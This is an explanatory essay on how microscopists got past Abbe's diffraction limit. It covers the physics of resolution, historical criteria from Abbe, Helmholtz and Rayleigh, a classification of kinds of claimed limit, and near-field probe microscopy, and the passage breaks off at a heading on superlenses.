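# Breaking the diffraction limit in microscopy, and what it says about claimed limits on AI

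## Resolution, diffraction and the kinds of limit

The diffraction limit is the limit that the spreading of waves sets on how fine a detail a microscope can show. For a good light microscope it is about half the wavelength of the light, or 200 to 250 nanometres (billionths of a metre). Human cells are much larger than this, but a virus is about 100 nanometres across and a protein about ten. The German physicist Ernst Abbe set out the limit in 1873, and most microscopists took it as final for more than a century. Since the 1990s, physicists and chemists have built light microscopes that show details ten or more times finer. Electron microscopes have a similar history. In 1936 Otto Scherzer proved that their ordinary round lenses always blur the image, and some sixty years later engineers found a way around the proof.

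People also claim limits for other technologies, including AI models and AI systems that improve AI. Whether the microscope is relevant to those claims depends on what kind of limit Abbe's was, and explaining that requires some optics.

### How a lens forms an image

Light leaves each point of an object as an expanding spherical wave. A converging lens is thickest in the middle, and light travels more slowly in glass than in air, so the lens delays the middle of each wavefront more than its edges. The wavefront leaves the lens curved the other way and converges on a point on the far side. Light from every part of the lens arrives there in step, crest on crest, so the point is bright.

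A little to one side of that point, the paths from the left and right edges of the lens differ in length, so the light waves begin to fall out of step. The change is gradual, because moving sideways by much less than a wavelength changes the path lengths by much less than a wavelength. Even a flawless lens therefore turns a point into a small disc with faint rings around it, called the point spread function. This blurring is caused by diffraction, the spreading of a wave as it passes through an opening. A narrower opening spreads the wave more, so a lens that takes in a wider cone of light makes a smaller spot. The numerical aperture (NA) measures the width of this cone. It is the refractive index of the medium (the factor by which it slows light) times the sine of the cone's half-angle, and good modern lenses reach about 1.4.

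Resolution is the smallest separation at which an instrument shows two details as separate. When two points are much closer together than the width of the point spread function, their images merge into one spot.

The same limit looks sharper in terms of patterns. Any image is a sum of regular stripes, some coarse and some fine, and the spatial frequency of a set of stripes is how many times it repeats per unit length. When light of wavelength λ falls straight onto stripes that repeat every distance *d*, some of it leaves at an angle θ, where sin θ = λ/*d*. Finer stripes send light out more steeply. Once the angle exceeds the half-angle of the lens's cone, the lens misses that light, and no trace of the stripes reaches the image. (Slanted illumination pushes the cut-off out by a factor of two, which is where the half in Abbe's half-wavelength comes from.)

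If *d* is smaller than λ, sin θ would have to exceed one, which is impossible. The fine stripes still affect the light, but only close to the object. The light has a total spatial frequency of 1/λ, and the stripes fix its component along the surface at 1/*d*. The component away from the surface is therefore √(1/λ² − 1/*d*²), which is the square root of a negative number when *d* is below λ. This means that the field decays exponentially with distance from the surface instead of travelling, and such a field is called an evanescent wave. With green light of 500 nanometres and stripes 100 nanometres apart, its strength falls to a little over a third within 16 nanometres. The region within about a wavelength of the object is called the near field, and the region beyond it, where ordinary lenses sit, is the far field.

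### Labels and photons

Many of the microscopes that got past Abbe's figure detect light from fluorophores, molecules that absorb light of one colour and emit another. Biologists attach these labels to a protein of interest and put a filter in front of the camera to block the illuminating colour, so that the protein glows against a dark background. Light can also switch a fluorophore between states that glow and states that don't. Each fluorophore has a photon budget, the number of photons it emits before the light destroys it.

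Photons arrive at random, so a count of *N* photons varies by about √*N* from one exposure to the next. This variation is called shot noise. A count of 100 is uncertain by about 10 percent, and a count of 10,000 by about 1 percent.

Shot noise also limits how precisely a camera can locate a single glowing molecule. Each photon lands somewhere within the blurred spot, and averaging the positions of *N* photons gives the centre with an uncertainty of roughly *s*/√*N*, where *s* is the spread of the spot. With a spread of 100 nanometres and 10,000 photons, the uncertainty is about one nanometre. This uncertainty, called the localization precision, is different from resolution, though the two are easily confused. If two identical molecules 20 nanometres apart glow at the same time, averaging locates the centre of their combined blur to about a nanometre but doesn't show that there are two molecules.

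### Four kinds of claimed limit

A limit may be a theorem, a conjecture that has survived many attempts to disprove it, a trend on a graph or a law of nature, and people tend to state all of them with the same confidence. In *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation*, Markov (2014) reviewed the limits that engineers and theorists had proposed for computers. He found that many were either too loose to matter or could be circumvented, after which a secondary limit applied.

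**Assumption-conditional limits** follow validly from stated premises but need not hold where a premise fails. Physicists call the purest examples no-go theorems. *Quantum Foundations Beyond Bell's Theorem* (2026) defines one as a formal argument that certain assumptions cannot all be true if a theory's predictions are, so at least one assumption must be given up. Solar cells are a simpler example. In 1961 William Shockley and Hans Queisser calculated the maximum efficiency of a cell with a single light-absorbing junction, now put at 33.7 percent. Photons below the cell's single energy threshold pass through unused, and photons above it lose their excess energy as heat. In July 2026 the Chinese manufacturer LONGi presented a cell with a certified efficiency of 35.5 percent, according to pv Europe's *LONGi lifts silicon-perovskite tandem cell efficiency to 35.5 percent*. This cell has two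 thresholds because LONGi stacked a layer of perovskite, a second light-absorbing material, on the silicon. Shockley and Queisser's calculation is still correct, but it applies only to cells with a single junction.

**Unproved conjectures.** Much of the security of internet commerce rests on the unproved belief that no ordinary computer can factor very large numbers in a feasible time. The evidence is that many capable people have looked for a fast method and not found one, but Hossenfelder (2010), in *At the Frontier of Knowledge*, argues that a long lack of progress can never show an impossibility to be fundamental. Someone may find a fast method, which would show that the limit never existed, or build a different kind of machine to which the limit doesn't apply. Markov notes that a quantum computer could in theory factor numbers efficiently even if no ordinary computer can.

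**Some claimed limits are extrapolations from a trend.** By the early 2010s the power that a transistor used was falling more slowly than its size. Engineers extended the curves and predicted that 99 percent of a chip would soon have to stay switched off at any moment. That forecast was too pessimistic, but the same industry had earlier been too optimistic. Its consensus roadmap projected that processors would run at 10 gigahertz by the 45-nanometre generation of chips, and they ran at 3 to 4. A trend alone has no premises to check, so it is hard to predict where it will change.

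**Fundamental limits** rest only on well-tested laws or on logic, so no change of design escapes them. Light travels six centimetres in one tick of a 5-gigahertz processor (200 trillionths of a second), and no rearrangement of the wiring will get a signal further in that time. Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every possible program, whether that program will ever stop running. His proof doesn't rule out settling the question for particular programs, and Markov points out that computer science teachers do this whenever they grade exams.

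The useful difference between a fundamental limit and an assumption-conditional one is what it would take to give up the premise. Giving up relativity would mean overturning a theory that has survived more than a century of tests, whereas a manufacturer can give up the single-junction premise by building a solar cell with more than one junction. Hossenfelder would say that nobody can ever be sure the distinction is real, and strictly she is right. In her words, "no proof is ever better than its assumptions", and since no experiment can show that a theory matches nature exactly, a physicist can only report what is impossible to the best of current knowledge.

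A fundamental limit can also be far too loose to be useful. Markov cites two calculations from basic physics that put the end of Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, 150 and 600 years away. The industry consensus at the time was 10 to 20 years.

### Bounds listed beside their assumptions

*Fundamental limits in photonics and electromagnetics* (Miller and Monticone, 2026; current version November), a tutorial, tabulates the main classes of bound on light and matter, with the assumptions behind each and the known ways around it. Recurring assumptions include that a system is linear (twice the input gives twice the output), time-invariant (it does not change while light passes through it) and passive (it adds no energy of its own). Three simplified entries follow.

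| Bound | What it assumes | Routes around it |
|---|---|---|
| How brightly light can focus at a point | Linear medium; sources within a given aperture, with fixed total power | A larger aperture |
| Light travels equally well in both directions between two points | Linear medium with no magnetic field or motion acting on it | A magnetic field or motion; nonlinear materials, within strict limits |
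| A longer delay of a pulse means a narrower range of frequencies | Linear, time-invariant device | Changing the device mid-pulse, for example by shutting a cavity on the pulse and reopening it later |

Theorists make these assumptions so that they can calculate the best that any device could do. They have to simplify the problem enough to find a true optimum while keeping the constraints that limit real devices, which Miller and Monticone call a balancing act. Every bound therefore depends on what the theorists held fixed.

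An engineer can use the list to see which devices already work close to their ceiling, where more design effort would gain little, and which could still improve tenfold or a hundredfold. Where a device has hit the ceiling, the engineer can also see which premises to attack. Chipmaking shows what can happen without such a list. Chipmakers print circuits with light, and Markov observes that, on a plain reading of Abbe's formula, a 193-nanometre laser could not print features smaller than about 69 nanometres. Manufacturers still used that laser for the 45- to 22-nanometre generations (the real features are somewhat larger than these names suggest). They lit the mask, the stencil that carries the circuit pattern, from chosen angles and distorted its shapes so that the blur produced the right pattern.

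Stating the limit on focusing carefully changes what it means. Miller and Monticone point out that the tightly focused beams physicists often call "diffraction-limited" maximize the brightness at one point, which is a different goal from minimizing the width. The width has no lower bound, even for light arriving from the far field, but very narrow spots take far more energy. Suppose the field must be zero at one place, have the value 1 a distance δ further on, and be zero again after another δ. Every wave available to build it has a wavelength much longer than δ, so over that stretch each wave is almost a straight line, and only its slight curvature, proportional to δ², helps to form the peak. The amplitudes must then grow as 1/δ², and the energy, which is proportional to the square of the amplitude, as 1/δ⁴. Most of that energy ends up in bright side lobes around the spot. Halving the width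 takes about ten times the energy, which might well be practical (the fourth-power rule would give sixteen, but it holds exactly only for very small spots). A tenfold reduction takes about 10,000 times the energy, which is almost never practical.

Such a table has gaps. Miller and Monticone deal mainly with linear, time-invariant systems and leave out noise and instruments that combine optics with computation. Much of what modern microscopists exploit falls outside that scope. The table can also include only assumptions that somebody has noticed.

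*Haag as a How-To Theorem* (2023) argues that researchers do harm when they treat the premises of a no-go theorem as beyond question, and uses voting as its example. Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining voters' rankings into a group ranking can meet a short list of reasonable conditions all at once. His theorem in effect showed which assumptions could be changed, and Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki avoided its conclusion by having voters grade the candidates instead of ranking them.

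### Questions to ask of a broken limit

To understand how people got past a limit, we can ask five questions: what assumptions the limit depended on, which one people dropped, what trade-offs that involved, how long it took, and what limit came next.

The first two questions are easy to answer for the solar cell: Shockley and Queisser assumed one junction, and LONGi used two. The drawback is that efficiency falls as the cell gets larger. pv Europe gives 34.3 percent for a cell of 261 square centimetres and 31.4 percent for the best complete module. The module is below the 33.7 percent limit that the small cell had passed, though ordinary single-junction modules do worse still. The time it took to beat the limit is harder to determine. The 2026 record came sixty-five years after the calculation, but cells stacked from much more expensive semiconductors had beaten 33.7 percent well before that,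 so the answer depends on whether we count to the first cell that beat the limit or the first affordable one. The next limit, for a silicon-perovskite pair, is around 43 percent and assumes two junctions.

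## Abbe's limit of 1873 and the Rayleigh criterion

In the 1860s microscope makers had no theoretical reason to expect a limit. If lenses only bend rays, better lenses and more magnification should reveal finer detail indefinitely. As late as 1869 the physicist Johann Listing was discussing ways to magnify up to 50,000 times, although magnification beyond about 800 times was not useful. But it was unclear why, of two equally well-made lenses with the same magnification, the one that took in the wider cone of light showed finer detail. The wider cone also made the image brighter, but Czapski recalled in *Die voraussichtlichen Grenzen der Leistungsfähigkeit des Mikroskops* (1891) that the advantage remained when observers evened out the brightness.

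Abbe was designing microscopes for the instrument maker Carl Zeiss in Jena by calculation, while other makers used trial and error. He needed to know how wide a cone of light a lens has to accept, because every dimension of the lens depends on it. *Beiträge zur Theorie des Mikroskops und der mikroskopischen Wahrnehmung* (1873) showed that this depends on the object being viewed. Fine structure splits the light that passes through it into separate beams, and the lens has to catch enough of them.

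### From a grating to the formula

When light of wavelength λ shines straight up through a glass plate ruled with fine parallel lines, it passes only through the gaps between the lines, which are a distance *d* apart. Each gap sends out a wave in all directions. In a direction tilted by an angle θ from the vertical, the wave from one gap travels *d* sin θ further than the wave from its neighbour. Where that extra distance is a whole number of wavelengths, the waves from all the gaps are in step and reinforce each other. At other angles they cancel. The light therefore leaves the plate as a few distinct beams: one straight on, a first diffracted beam on each side where *d* sin θ = λ, a second pair where *d* sin θ = 2λ, and so on.

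The lens recombines these beams to form the image. A single beam is evenly bright, so by itself it gives a blank field. Two beams that cross at an angle produce stripes, bright where crest meets crest and dark where crest meets trough. The lens must therefore take in at least two neighbouring beams to show the lines. Abbe's criterion was that no microscope can separate details so close together that the first diffracted beam misses the lens when the direct beam enters it.

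With the light coming straight up, the direct beam passes through the middle of the lens, and the first diffracted beam gets in only if θ is no larger than α, the half-angle of the lens's cone. The finest visible spacing is then

*d* = λ / sin α.

Now tilt the illumination until the direct beam only just enters at one edge of the lens. The lens needs only one diffracted beam, and that beam can enter at the opposite edge. Neighbouring waves now differ by *d* sin α on the way in and by another *d* sin α on the way out, so the condition becomes 2*d* sin α = λ, and the finest spacing halves. The last step is to fill the space between object and lens with a liquid of refractive index *n*, which shortens the wavelength to λ/*n*. Passon and Grebe-Ellis (2016), in *Wie ist das optische Auflösungsvermögen definiert*, take the same steps to reach the familiar result:

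*d* = λ / (2*n* sin α) = λ / (2NA).

For green light of 500 nanometres and a numerical aperture of 1.4, straight illumination gives 357 nanometres and fully slanted illumination gives 179.

Abbe tested the theory by blocking some of the beams inside the microscope. Different structures gave identical images when he made their beams match, and a single structure gave different images when he let different beams through. One of his examples was *Pleurosigma angulatum*, an alga with a finely patterned glassy shell, which microscopists used to test their lenses. Its shell produces six diffracted beams at about 65 degrees for blue light, which corresponds to rows 480 nanometres apart. The lens can catch only these six and the direct beam, and together these always produce a hexagonal pattern. Abbe concluded that no microscope could show whether the marks on the shell were bumps, pits or variations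 in density, because any of these at the same spacing would give the same image.

### What Abbe's figure took for granted

Abbe's 56-page article contains no formula and gives the limit in words. In his best-known sentence, he put it at half the wavelength of blue light and predicted that no microscope would ever pass it by a significant amount. He reported that observers had already reached this limit with the finest known algal markings and the finest lines that the instrument maker Nobert could rule on glass. Abbe's limit was tight when he published it, unlike the bounds on computing that Markov found too loose to matter.

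Abbe's sentence sets a stricter limit than his formula. It leaves out *n* sin α because he believed that even a lens immersed in liquid could not take in appreciably more light than a full 180-degree cone in air, which amounts to a numerical aperture of 1. (He didn't say whether he meant the wavelength in air or in the liquid, but his argument only works for air.) This was the first premise to fail, and Abbe helped to overturn it. By 1889, sixteen years after he wrote "never", the Zeiss workshop had built a lens of numerical aperture 1.60 to his calculations. The formula still held, and for blue light of 450 nanometres it put the new limit at 141 nanometres instead of 225.

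Czapski, who also worked in Jena, then asked how much smaller the formula allowed *d* to be. He saw only two ways to reduce it: raise the aperture or shorten the wavelength. The angle was already close to its maximum, so a higher aperture needed a liquid with a higher refractive index, and the thin glass over the specimen and the material around the specimen had to match it. The available materials were compounds of mercury, sulphur, arsenic and phosphorus, which gave off poisonous fumes or could explode when heated, and they often destroyed biological specimens. Czapski put the practical limit for living matter at an aperture of 1.40 to 1.45, and ordinary lenses for biology still stop at about that value.

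Shortening the wavelength offered more improvement. Going from 550 to 440 nanometres improves resolution as much as raising the aperture from 1.40 to 1.75. Abbe noted in 1873 that photographic plates, which respond to shorter waves than the eye does, should record structures 1.5 times finer. Czapski thought 350 nanometres was the shortest wavelength anyone could hope to use in the foreseeable future, because glass absorbs most light with a wavelength much below that. Microscopists later turned to electrons, which have far shorter wavelengths.

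### Verdet, Helmholtz and Rayleigh

According to *Recognizing the diffraction limit*, the French physicist Émile Verdet pointed out before Abbe, in 1869, that diffraction limits microscopes. Verdet observed that opticians had nearly eliminated the geometrical errors of lenses and mirrors, yet the best telescopes still showed a star as a small disc. He concluded that removing those errors could not improve optical instruments indefinitely. His calculations were for telescopes, but the results were similar to those that Abbe and Helmholtz later reached for microscopes.

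Helmholtz supplied the mathematical proof a year after Abbe's article, in *On the Limits of the Optical Capacity of the Microscope* (1874). Starting from the image instead of the object, he extended a law of Lagrange's to show that, as light passes through a series of lenses, the product of the image size, the sine of the light cone's half-angle and the refractive index stays constant. Magnifying an object a thousand times therefore makes the cone of light that forms each image point about a thousand times narrower. Light in such a narrow cone diffracts as if it had come through a pinhole, spreading each image point into fringes of width λ/(2 sin α′), where α′ is the cone's half-angle at the image. For an object in air, the magnification is sin α/sin α′, where α is the half-angle at the object, so dividing the fringe width by the magnification gives a corresponding width on the object of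 λ/(2 sin α).

Helmholtz's result does not depend on how the instrument is built, so he could call it an "impassable limit" for every microscope. For yellow-green light and the widest possible cone in air, he calculated a limit of 275 nanometres. A photograph of another alga showed lines about 250 to 263 nanometres apart, and he attributed this finer detail to the blue light that acts on photographic plates. He distrusted a report from the 1850s of lines about 195 nanometres apart because later observers had not come close to matching it. Helmholtz had finished his work before he learned of Abbe's, and he published it anyway because Abbe had left out the proofs.

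Neither Abbe nor Helmholtz settled the case of objects that emit their own light. Abbe's argument concerns objects lit by another source, where the wave crests from neighbouring gaps in the object keep a fixed relation to each other. The points of a glowing object emit independently, so their light has no such relation. Helmholtz thought that independent points might escape diffraction altogether. He tried to approximate them by focusing an image of a bright cloud onto the object, so that each part of the object received light from a different part of the cloud. He reported that the fringes didn't change, and attributed this to light from neighbouring points that was still partly in step.

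Glowing points would not have helped. Within the lens's cone of light, rays from opposite edges form the finest stripes, which are λ/(2NA) apart. The blurred spot of a single point therefore contains no finer pattern, and neither does any sum of such spots. In 1896, the English physicist Lord Rayleigh became the first to treat illuminated and self-luminous objects together. He complained that microscopists knew much about this subject that physicists did not, "and vice versâ".

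### Rayleigh's criterion and the eye

The Rayleigh criterion gives a different limit. In 1835 the astronomer George Airy calculated the disc and rings that a telescope with a round opening makes of a star. In 1874 Rayleigh proposed calling two points resolved when the centre of one disc falls on the first dark ring of the other. For a slit-shaped opening, the first dark place would lie λ/(2NA) from the centre, where the paths from the two edges of the opening differ by a whole wavelength and each ray from one half cancels a ray from the other. A round opening has less of its area near the edges, which pushes the dark ring out to 0.61λ/NA, or 218 nanometres with the same green light and lens.

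At that separation the brightness midway between the two points is about a quarter lower than at the peaks. Rayleigh chose this separation when the detector was the human eye, which can't see very small differences in brightness. Arthur Schuster objected in 1904 that the required dip depended on the observer's physiology, and he wanted the central discs not to overlap at all. C. M. Sparrow argued in 1916 that two points are resolved until the dip disappears, which suits a detector that can register any difference in brightness. In 1927 W. V. Houston used the width of the spot at half its peak brightness as the limit, which is easy to measure and also works for spots that have no dark ring.

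| Criterion | Two points count as resolved when | Separation at 500 nm, NA 1.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Schuster | their central discs no longer overlap | 436 nm |
| Rayleigh | the centre of one lies on the first dark ring of the other | 218 nm |
| Houston | they are one half-brightness width apart | 184 nm |
| Sparrow | any dip remains between them | 169 nm |

The largest of these figures is more than two and a half times the smallest, for the same lens and the same light. Astronomers had evidence of this arbitrariness before Rayleigh wrote. In 1867 William Dawes reported from long observation that a telescope one inch across just separates two stars 4.56 arcseconds apart. Rayleigh's rule gives about 5.5 arcseconds for the same telescope, so practised observers were already separating stars about a sixth closer together than the rule allows.

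Abbe's limit of 179 nanometres is different because the contrast of a set of stripes in the image falls to exactly zero as their spacing shrinks to λ/(2NA), so a better eye or camera can't recover them. Sparrow's figure can be smaller than Abbe's because two isolated points, unlike a repeating pattern, produce coarse variations as well as fine ones. The coarse variations pass through the lens and differ slightly from those of a single point.

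All these criteria also assume an image without noise. Physics educators at the University of Wuppertal conclude that resolution has no limit in principle and depends only on the signal's strength and noise. This is true for two isolated points whose blur the observer knows exactly, because enough light will eventually show that their combined spot is slightly wider than a single point's. It isn't true for an unknown extended pattern, because its finest stripes don't appear in the image at all.

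### The assumptions in the derivation

Besides the wavelength and the aperture, Abbe's limit depends on five conditions that the formula doesn't show.

**The lens collects light in the far field.** The derivation includes only beams that travel away from the object. It leaves out the evanescent wave, which a probe can detect if it is held close enough to the surface.

**The illumination is uniform.** Abbe tilted the light but always spread it evenly over the object. Structured illumination uses stripes of light instead. These combine with the object's fine stripes, as two overlapping net curtains do, to produce a coarser pattern that the lens can pass.

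The diffraction limit assumes that the object responds linearly to light. The image is then a blurred copy of the object multiplied by the illumination, so all its detail must come from those two. Fluorophores respond nonlinearly when strong light saturates them or switches them off, and STED microscopy depends on this.

The limit assumes that all the points shine at once. The spots from neighbouring fluorophores merge only because the camera records them in the same exposure. If the fluorophores glow in different exposures, the camera records two separate spots, and a computer can locate the centre of each. PALM and STORM do this for millions of molecules.

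**The observer knows nothing about the object beforehand.** Abbe's alga illustrates this condition. The image couldn't show whether the shell had bumps or pits, because both would produce the same beams, but somebody who knew from other evidence that it had pits could read their spacing from the image. Helmholtz similarly allowed that objects below his limit might occasionally be "half seen, half guessed at". How far computation can turn such guesses into reliable detail depends on what the observer knows and on the noise.

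Of the four kinds of limit, Abbe's is assumption-conditional. Its five conditions describe how everyone used a microscope in 1873, and none of them is a law of nature. Some would hardly have seemed like choices at the time, because nobody had a label that light could switch on and off.

### How far Abbe thought the limit reached

Near the end of the 1873 article, Abbe wrote that the microscope's capacity was completely exhausted at his limit unless someone introduced factors wholly outside his theory. He then claimed, without any such qualification, that no microscope had ever shown, or could ever show, a real feature of an object that a normal eye could not already see at a sharp magnification of 800. He was disputing reports, mainly from England, of extraordinary results with very strong lenses.

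In 1880 Abbe wrote that his theory did not cover objects that shine by themselves, but that this made no practical difference "as long as there are no microscopic fireflies". Fluorophores are very nearly microscopic fireflies, but Abbe was wrong to suppose that glowing objects followed different laws. A cell full of fluorophores that all glow together obeys the same limit as a ruled grating. Abbe did at some point test gratings of glowing wire, and Czapski reported in 1891 that the results agreed with Helmholtz's theory. Glowing labels helped to break the limit only once microscopists could control which ones glowed and when.

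Writers on super-resolution often quote a more hopeful passage, in which Abbe says that human genius may one day find a way past the limit. He adds that the instruments that do so will "only share the term microscope with the instruments of our time", in the translation printed in Carmichael's *The Resolution Revolution* (1994). Carmichael dates the passage to 1876 but cites the volume and page numbers of the 1873 article. The passage appears neither where that article states the limit nor in its conclusion. The date suggests a more likely source, *Bericht über die wissenschaftlichen Apparate auf der Londoner internationalen Ausstellung* (1878), in which Abbe, Kronecker and colleagues described the instruments shown at a London exhibition in 1876. Abbe wrote the chapter on microscopes.

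That chapter ends much less hopefully. Abbe expected real progress from better glass, more exact workmanship and better correction of colour errors, even if none of these raised the absolute limit. He wrote that anyone who approached the task in a fundamentally different way would fail, as others had in the past, because of the barriers that the nature of things sets against human illusions.

If both passages come from the same chapter, Abbe probably meant that unknown physical processes might one day pass the limit, but that no new arrangement of lenses and light would. That forecast fits the electron microscope fairly well, but it is a worse fit for the fluorescence microscopes that broke his limit, since they use visible light and ordinary lenses of about the aperture Czapski thought was the practical maximum.

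Czapski stated more clearly than Abbe had that the limit was conditional. He wrote in 1891 that nobody can predict what means a future genius will find, and that a limit therefore makes sense only relative to the means, conditions and theoretical understanding of its day.

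## Near-field probes and superlenses

A microscope can resolve detail finer than half a wavelength if it picks up the evanescent wave, which carries that detail but stays close to the object's surface. Physicists have tried to pick up this wave in two ways. One is to hold a tiny probe inside the near field, which materials scientists now do routinely. The other is to build a superlens, a lens that strengthens the evanescent wave before it dies away. Superlenses work, but more than twenty years after physicists first proposed them, few people use them.

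### How fast fine detail fades

Suppose that an object has stripes that repeat every distance *d*, and that *d* is smaller than the wavelength λ. At a height *z* above the surface, the strength of the evanescent field is proportional to

e^(−*z*/ℓ), where 1/ℓ = 2π√(1/*d*² − 1/λ²).

The field falls to 37 percent of its strength over each distance ℓ. When the stripes are much finer than the wavelength, the 1/λ² term hardly matters and ℓ is about a sixth of *d*, whatever the colour of the light.

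For stripes 50 nanometres apart in light of 500 nanometres, the decay length ℓ is 8 nanometres. The field falls to 0.2 percent of its surface value at a height of 50 nanometres and to about 4 parts in a million at 100. One wavelength away, it is less than one part in 10²⁷, so an instrument has to collect the detail near the surface. A one-watt green lamp shining since the Big Bang would have emitted about 10³⁶ photons, and the shot noise in a count of all of them would still be about a billion times larger than the signal one wavelength away.

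Some physicists doubted that near-field imaging could beat the diffraction limit even in principle. In *Single Molecules, Cells, and Super-Resolution Optics*, Betzig (2014) recalls hearing as a student in the 1980s that it would break Abbe's law, or even the uncertainty principle. The uncertainty principle requires a tightly confined wave to contain a wide range of spatial frequencies. Lecture notes from the Humboldt University of Berlin use this to derive Abbe's limit. In travelling light, the spatial frequency along the surface can't exceed the total of 1/λ, so the light can't be confined to much less than half a wavelength. In an evanescent wave, the component along the surface has no upper limit, because the component pointing away from the surface is imaginary. The uncertainty principle holds in both cases, but it gives Abbe's limit only for travelling light.

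### From Synge's letter to a working microscope

In April 1928 Edward Hutchinson Synge, a private scholar living near Dublin, wrote to Albert Einstein proposing a way past the diffraction limit. He wanted to put a gold particle, much smaller than the wavelength of the light, on a quartz slide and light it from below at such a shallow angle that the slide's surface reflected all the light that missed the particle. Only the particle would then send light upwards. A thin biological section just above the particle would receive this light before the light could spread. By moving the section and recording the brightness at each position, Synge could build an image whose resolution depended on the size of the particle. From there, he wrote, "everything comes to depend upon technical perfection".

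Einstein replied within two weeks that the principle was sound but the arrangement was useless. Light reflecting inside a slide leaves an evanescent wave all over its surface. A section close enough to benefit from the particle would also pick up this wave, and the whole field would light up. If the section were more than a wavelength away, the instrument would do little better than an ordinary microscope. According to the translation in *1928* (2024), a post on the optics blog Skulls in the Stars, Einstein suggested using a tiny hole in an opaque layer as the light source instead. Synge's paper, submitted that May, describes a hole 10 nanometres across, held a fraction of that distance from the section. The section moves past the hole in steps of 10 nanometres. The editors of the Einstein Papers think Synge's letter was probably the first description of scanning in microscopy.

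Nobody in 1928 could make such a hole or hold it so close to a specimen. Others reinvented the idea several times, as Lukas Novotny recounts in Physics Today (2011), and some tested it with longer waves, which allowed larger parts. In 1972 Eric Ash and George Nicholls at University College London passed microwaves with a wavelength of 3 centimetres through a hole 1.5 millimetres wide and scanned it over a metal grating. Evident's *Aperture Scanning of a Line Grating* reports that they easily resolved lines and gaps of half a millimetre each, and gives the resolution as a sixtieth of the wavelength. Abbe counted a line and a gap together, which makes the resolution a thirtieth of the wavelength, still 15 times finer than half a wavelength. Betzig says the result settled his own doubts.

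The precise positioning came from the scanning tunnelling microscope, which researchers at IBM's laboratory near Zurich invented in 1981. It steers a sharp metal tip less than a nanometre above a surface. The next year Dieter Pohl and colleagues in the same laboratory recorded the first scans with visible light that beat the diffraction limit, 54 years after Synge's paper. Their probe was a sharp piece of quartz with a metal coating and a tiny opening at the point. In 1984 they reported a resolution of a twentieth of the wavelength.

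### Why small holes pass so little light

The next limit was brightness. In 1944 Hans Bethe calculated how much light gets through a hole of radius *a*, much smaller than the wavelength, in a thin and perfectly conducting screen. As a fraction of the light that falls on the hole, the main term in the formula, which *Optical antennas and plasmonics* (2009) sets out, is

(64/27π²) × (2π*a*/λ)⁴.

Electrons in the metal move to cancel the electric field along its surface, and a small hole barely disturbs them. The disturbance acts as a tiny antenna on the far side, and an antenna much shorter than the wavelength radiates very weakly. With light of 500 nanometres, a hole 50 nanometres wide passes about 0.2 percent of the light that falls on it, and Synge's 10-nanometre hole would pass about 4 parts in a million. Because 25 times less light also falls on the smaller hole, its total output is about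 16,000 times lower. The output is proportional to the sixth power of the hole's width, so halving the width reduces the output by a factor of 64.

Better probes recovered some of the loss. Betzig, Trautman and colleagues (1991), in *Breaking the Diffraction Barrier*, reported a resolution of about 12 nanometres and signals 10,000 to a million times stronger than those from earlier probes. They heated an optical fibre with a laser, pulled it until the end was as little as 20 nanometres across, and coated the sides with aluminium. A gradual taper keeps the light in the core of the fibre until the last few micrometres (Physics Today, 1994). Beyond that point the tip is too narrow for a travelling wave, and the light becomes evanescent inside the probe. By the sixth-power rule, even a million times more light only makes up for a hole ten times narrower.

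Few laboratories could reliably achieve a resolution of 12 nanometres. In *Near-Field Optical Microscopy and Spectroscopy with Pointed Probes*, Novotny and Stranick (2006) doubted that probes with a hole at the tip would ever resolve details smaller than 50 nanometres reproducibly and without artefacts. Light penetrates a short way into the aluminium coating around the hole, so the hole is effectively wider than it looks. Smaller holes also let less light through, and a brighter laser only partly compensates, because the coating absorbs most of the light that doesn't get out and heats up.

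Even a brighter probe would have to stay within a few tens of nanometres of a 50-nanometre detail to see it, so it could scan the membrane of a cell but not the structures inside. In 1993 Betzig and Robert Chichester used a fibre probe to make the first fluorescence images of single molecules on a surface. Betzig's interest in single molecules later led him to a far-field method. Other researchers soon found that ordinary microscopes could detect single molecules too, and most of them stopped using near-field probes, which were much harder to operate.

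### Scattering tips

Most near-field microscopes that physicists use today have a sharp metal tip instead of a hole. A laser shines on the tip just above the surface and drives electric charge into its point, which concentrates the field there much as Synge's gold particle would have done. The tip also turns some of the evanescent field into travelling light, which a distant detector can collect. The resolution depends on the radius of the tip, about 15 nanometres in *Quantum Light Nano-Imaging* (2026), and not on the wavelength. *Near-field optical microscopy by elastic light scattering from a tip* (Keilmann and Hillenbrand, 2004) reported a resolution of 20 nanometres with infrared light of 10 micrometres, a five-hundredth of the wavelength.

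Einstein's objection also applies here, in a different form, because the laser lights up everything around the tip as well. Vibrating the tip up and down separates the signal from this background. The background hardly changes over a few tens of nanometres, so it varies smoothly, mostly at the frequency of the vibration. The near-field signal rises steeply as the tip approaches the surface, so it comes in short bursts, which also have components at two, three and four times that frequency. The electronics keep only these higher multiples.

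These instruments routinely resolve 10 to 100 nanometres, and companies sell them. *Moiré-enabled polariton control in large-angle twisted bilayer graphene* (2026) used a commercial one with infrared light of 5.5 to 11.5 micrometres. Electron and tunnelling microscopes show finer detail, but they reveal little about what a surface is made of. Light reveals more because materials absorb and scatter it differently, so materials scientists put up with a difficult instrument to get that information.

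The best laboratory resolution is far finer than the routine range. Shiotari, Nishida and colleagues reached one nanometre with 633-nanometre red light (*Scattering near-field optical microscopy at 1-nm resolution using ultralow tip oscillation amplitudes*, 2024). A tip that swings through tens of nanometres spends most of its time too far away to sense the most tightly confined part of the field, so they cut the swing to about one nanometre. At a tenth of a nanometre, the signal disappeared into the noise. They could distinguish islands of silicon one atom thick from the silver underneath, but only at 8 degrees above absolute zero, in ultrahigh vacuum, and about 30 times more slowly than a normal tunnelling-microscope scan. Images at the first two multiples of the vibration frequency mostly followed the height of the tip, and an operator who relied on them would have mistaken topography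 for an optical difference. Only the third and fourth multiples showed a difference between the materials.

In *Atomic-Scale Optical Microscopy with Continuous-Wave Mid-Infrared Radiation*, Schiegl, Bergbauer and colleagues (2026) went further by a different mechanism. When they brought the tip to within about a tenth of a nanometre of electrical contact with a gold surface, the signal rose sharply. At such distances the light's electric field makes electrons tunnel back and forth across the gap, and the moving electrons emit light. The team estimates that one electron crosses every hundred cycles of the light. At the edges of single-atom steps in the gold, the brightness changed over about 0.13 nanometres. "We are no longer limited by how tightly light can be confined," Bergbauer said in the University of Regensburg's *A quantum leap in optical microscopy* (2026). But the optical image closely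 matched a map of the tunnelling current, so at this scale the light mainly shows how easily electrons cross the gap. A tunnelling microscope already measures that, though not as fast as the light oscillates.

### Pendry's perfect lens

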